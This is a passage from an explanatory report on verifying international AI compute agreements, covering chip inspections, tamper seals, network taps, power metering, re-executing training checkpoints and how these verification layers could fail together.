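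## Inspections and outside monitors that do not rely on the chip's word

A verifier who does not know how hard an enclosure is to defeat can still inspect a random sample of enclosures for damage. A copied attestation key does not let an owner forge this evidence, because the evidence does not come from the chip. Network taps and power meters outside the chips can provide more evidence of this kind.

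### How many chips an inspector has to examine

Suppose an owner has altered a share *p* of the chips, and an inspector who examines an altered chip has a chance *s* of recognising it. Each randomly chosen chip then has a chance *ps* of exposing the owner. After *n* chips, the chance of at least one discovery is about

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

The table assumes that the owner has altered 1% of the chips.

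| Chance of recognising an altered chip (*s*) | Chance of a discovery in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample hardly depends on the size of the fleet. A sample of 300 reveals about as much about a million chips as about 10,000, so inspection costs the largest owners less per chip they own.

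Altering 1% of a fleet could be worth an owner's trouble. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. She wrote it as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A hundred of those GPUs could reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in

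10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

If an inspector spread 300 inspections evenly over a year, only about 95 would fall within those 116 days. Even with *s* = 1, the chance of finding the alterations before the run ended would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁵ ≈ 62%. Lasting damage might still expose the owner later, but only after the model had been trained.

These figures assume that the verifier picks the chips, that the owner cannot swap an altered chip for a sound one before the inspector reaches it, and that each inspection is an independent chance to detect an alteration. The last assumption is reasonable if inspectors miss half of the alterations through haste. But if there is a 50% chance that the inspector's equipment cannot detect the owner's method at all, the 300 inspections have either a 95% chance of success or none. That averages 48%, and more inspections cannot raise the average above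 50%.

### Attacks that leave nothing to find

Some of the attacks described earlier leave physical evidence, such as a partly ground-away chip package or a DDRop board still in its slot. An inspector on a surprise visit could find the board, but only by reaching the server before a technician removed the board.

Other attacks reduce *s* to close to zero. An owner who copied a key using a voltage fault, a TEE.fail interposer or the timing attack on TPMs could show the inspector an undamaged chip that still held the original key.

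Altered firmware is easier to find than a copied key because it has to stay on the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, suggest scanning the memory that stores the first piece of start-up code. This check doesn't rely on output from possibly malicious firmware, but it can't detect copied keys.

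A verifier can make otherwise traceless attacks leave evidence by sealing the server in a case. An owner needs access to the power pins to cause a voltage fault and to the memory slots to fit an interposer, so either attack would require opening the case. The value of *s* then depends mostly on how well the seal records that someone opened the case.

### The poor record of seals

A seal is meant to record entry, not prevent it. Cutting a seal off does not defeat it, because the inspector will see that it is gone. To defeat it, someone has to open and restore it, or replace it with a copy, without the inspector noticing.

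A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, spent years analysing hundreds of government and commercial seals. These ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and their prices differed by a factor of up to 10,000. The team showed that people could defeat all of them quickly with tools and supplies that almost anyone can get. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94 seals and included computer equipment among the uses it considered. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), reported a fuller assessment of 198 seals. By 2010, the team had studied 244 designs, of which more than half were in use for critical purposes and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

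The team's leader warned in Johnston (2006), *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, that manufacturers, sellers and users usually overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat, often greatly. Raspberry Pi likewise overestimated the difficulty of laser attacks. A verifier should therefore measure *s* instead of accepting the manufacturer's estimate. It could have a skilled team defeat some seals, mix them with untouched ones and count how many of the defeated seals the inspectors identify.

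Nuclear inspectors still use seals because they do not rely on seals alone. In a press release about the team's work, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that if someone can defeat one of a security programme's seals, the programme has not automatically failed. It added that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had asked the team for advice.

The IAEA also uses tamper-evident cameras, and its inspectors read the recorded data on site while the facility's owner supervises. They check buildings for hidden rooms and pipes during construction. A state that could restore a broken seal perfectly would still have to explain the camera footage. Baker and colleagues note that if the state refuses to cooperate, others can presume it has something to hide.

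Seals could also improve. An ordinary seal must preserve evidence of a break-in until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair the seal. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) proposed four devices meant to avoid this weakness. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret that proves nobody has opened it, and erases the secret when someone does, so the intruder cannot recover it from the seal. But an owner who managed to copy the secret first could put it back, so this design again requires protecting a key.

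### The case for tamper evidence

For on-chip verification, Baker and colleagues want secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, with random inspections to check for signs of tampering. They consider tamper-proofing useful but not required.

This lower standard can be enough because an owner who cheats secretly has to avoid discovery every time. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI's governance team, applies the rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the gain. If cheating is worth $1 billion to an owner, a penalty of about $1.3 billion is enough to deter it when the chance of discovery is 78%, but the penalty would have to exceed $33 billion if the chance were 3%.

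Seals also do less harm when they break by accident, since this only leads to an inspection, while a false alarm in a tamper-responding enclosure may destroy a working accelerator.

Tamper evidence is useless on a chip that no inspector ever visits. If an owner moves a thousand chips to a secret site, inspectors will never see the broken seals. The only protection against this is a chip that needs permission to keep working and that the owner cannot alter. Tamper-proofing is therefore most valuable for chips the verifier has lost track of, but the owner can also attack those chips without interruption.

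### Recording the traffic between chips

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. GPUs exchange data constantly during training, so an undeclared run should produce traffic that the declared work does not account for. Baker and colleagues consider flexHEG a closely related proposal.

Designers of taps face the same choice as flexHEG's designers. Taps between chips would record the most but would have to be built into Nvidia's proprietary links. Taps between servers would be easier to add but would miss what happens inside each server. Even between servers, a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples or process the data immediately. The verifier would then have to show that the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

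If the GPUs encrypted their traffic, as Blackwell allows, a verifier who tapped it could not read it unless the owner shared the keys.

### Measuring power and counting chip-hours

Power sensors don't need to read the owner's data. The verifier counts how many hours the chips were active and checks whether the declared work accounts for them:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

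Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, which makes it the hardest number to estimate.

For example, 1,000 GPUs running for 30 days use 720,000 chip-hours. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. Suppose the owner declares 10²⁴ operations and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation. The declared work then accounts for

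10²⁴ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours,

or 96% of the total. But if the owner's engineers had actually achieved 50%, the declared work would have taken only 556,000 chip-hours. The other 164,000, or 23% of the total, would have been free for secret work. The verifier could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest owner who achieved 40% would then be unable to explain a similar share of its time.

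Baker and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by modeling each workload better or helping honest owners run their programs more efficiently. The gap will not close completely, because training speed varies, as it did by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. The verifier could also compare the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce, as Kimpson's detector does, though an owner might finish the work in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern. Someone would also have to check the building for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

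### Repeating samples of the declared work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A verifier could choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on a trusted machine and compare the result with the later checkpoint. By the same formula as for inspections, if 0.1% of the declared training segments are false and repeating a false segment always exposes it, 3,000 repeats have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

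An owner could try to prepare false records that pass inspection. The declared training program might copy finished values out of the training data instead of learning anything. Or the owner might join the records of two separate runs, so that the only false segment is the one at the join, which random sampling would probably miss. The best defence so far is to make the model's starting values and the order of its training data verifiably random, because the owner needs to control them to prepare a false record. Researchers have tested such defences in only a few experiments, and random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training.

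Repeating declared work can show that the declaration is true but not that it is complete, because the owner could have carried out another run in secret. Baker and colleagues therefore combine this check with power sensors, which can reveal chip-hours that the declaration doesn't account for.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The layers are meant for agreements between states about activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

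| Layer | Evidence it could provide | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code and data that each chip used | A flaw in every chip, or a dishonest manufacturer |
| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | A hidden cable, or encryption |
| Power and other sensors, with re-execution | Chip-hours that the declared work does not explain | A hidden power supply, or a poor estimate of utilisation |
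| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | A small, well-rehearsed team |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and informants | Good counter-intelligence |

On-chip features could provide the most precise evidence, since outside monitors have to infer what a chip is doing. But Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip verification faces severe and unsolved security problems. The same chip has to do the AI work and check it, so better security can mean a slower chip or a later release. The verifier may not trust the company that designed the chip, and the chip's owner controls the room where it is kept. Many hardware flaws are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

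The experts said that chipmakers also rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Rewards for reporting even critical hardware flaws seldom exceed $100,000. The interviews took place in 2024, before researchers published the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks, which make the conclusion more convincing. However, Baker and colleagues do not rule out that existing features are secure enough.

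Outside devices avoid some of these problems. The verifier can buy them from a supplier it trusts, put security ahead of speed and add them to chips already in use. But specialised devices also have a poor security record, as attacks on TPMs and the IBM 4758 showed. Some of the necessary taps and sensors also do not exist yet.

The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. Every relevant employee could regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that a visit would not reveal who had reported a violation. These layers work best when a violation involves many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. A secret project might need far fewer people, and the number could fall further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

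### Two views from MIRI

The two MIRI publications differ on where to put the effort. Gloria Z wants to build on TEEs because companies already use them to sell private AI services and so have a commercial reason to improve them. An auditor could use attestations from the same TEEs to check that a service applied its safety rules, without reading anyone's conversations.

She also identifies a gap that would remain even if nobody could break a TEE. An attestation covers only one virtual machine. The owner can start a second, unmonitored one on the same computer, and the first will still truthfully attest that it is following the rules. The owner could then evade the controls secretly, without attacking the chip, by running work on the second machine. To detect this unreported computing, the verifier needs the power meters, traffic records and repeated samples described above. She finds it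 hardest to accept that Intel, AMD and Nvidia create or certify the keys, so each company could in principle certify false reports.

Cankaya thinks researchers should give much lower priority to building complex chips that rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to make mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's system instead lets each side rely on its own computers:

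1. A tap on the cable that connects a group of servers to the outside computes fingerprints of the traffic. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier.
2. The owner keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and a log of the work it belongs to.
3. The verifier later chooses some fingerprints at random. The owner has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
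4. Computers belonging to each side check the traffic against the fingerprints and repeat the work. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

The owner cannot rewrite the records afterwards, because altered traffic would no longer match the fingerprints. The owner also receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it would be hard for the verifier's equipment to leak secrets. Both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as glass-fibre splitters that they can examine under a microscope.

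A copied attestation key would not help an owner deceive this system, so it addresses secret disabling better than another layer of attestation would. The system is only a draft, and it assumes that the servers cannot communicate except through the tapped cable. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden cables, radio signals and data sent along power lines. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring a service that answers users, because training involves more servers and much faster connections between them. Cankaya doesn't explain how to find data centres the owner has not declared.

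### Which layers could fail together

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". If that were fully true, combining them would be very effective. Suppose three layers each have a 20% chance of missing a violation. Independent layers would all miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the owner has one trick that defeats all three. The chance of missing the violation is then

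0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 11%.

Adding a fourth or fifth layer that is vulnerable to the same trick would hardly change this result.

A secret data centre is one such trick. On-chip reports, taps and power meters would all miss it, because they cover only chips the verifier knows about. Tracking chips from the factory onwards, with inspections along the way, would address this, but chips sold before tracking began would be hard to include. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a rational owner will cheat there.

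The taps and power meters depend on the same guards and building inspections. An owner who could install a hidden rack with its own power and network cables would evade the taps and meters. Cameras might record the work, but one corrupt guard could both let the technicians in and tamper with the cameras.

A manufacturer could also make the on-chip checks and the re-execution fail together. The verifier may want a few chips of the same model as the owner's, to repeat the owner's work or learn how much power it should use. If the manufacturer is helping the owner, it could build the same backdoor into the verifier's chips, and the repeated work would match the false declaration. To guard against this, the verifier could convert some of the work to run on a different manufacturer's chips, or compare the results with a model of how the chip should behave.

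The layers that rely on people also share a weakness, because a small, loyal and closely watched group can resist informants, interviewers and spies. But these layers fail for different reasons from the technical ones. Installing a hidden rack takes electricians and technicians, and any of them might talk. A verifier therefore probably gains more from pairing power meters with a whistleblower programme than from adding network taps that depend on the same guards as the meters.

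### What outside monitoring would demand of owners

Precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one for each rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. Cankaya expects owners and governments to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

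Owners would also have to give a rival's equipment access to their most valuable secrets. Taps handle model data and customers' messages, and a dishonest verifier could use them for spying or sabotage. To reduce this risk, both sides could agree on a simple design, take apart random samples and restrict what the devices can send. Some information could still leak. In Cankaya's system, the verifier's computer could signal one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

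Some fingerprints will fail to match without any cheating, because of a software mistake or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but owners could easily hide cheating if the verifier accepted every excuse. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on how far an investigation can go when a fault has no obvious explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of the suspect cluster or partial penalties.
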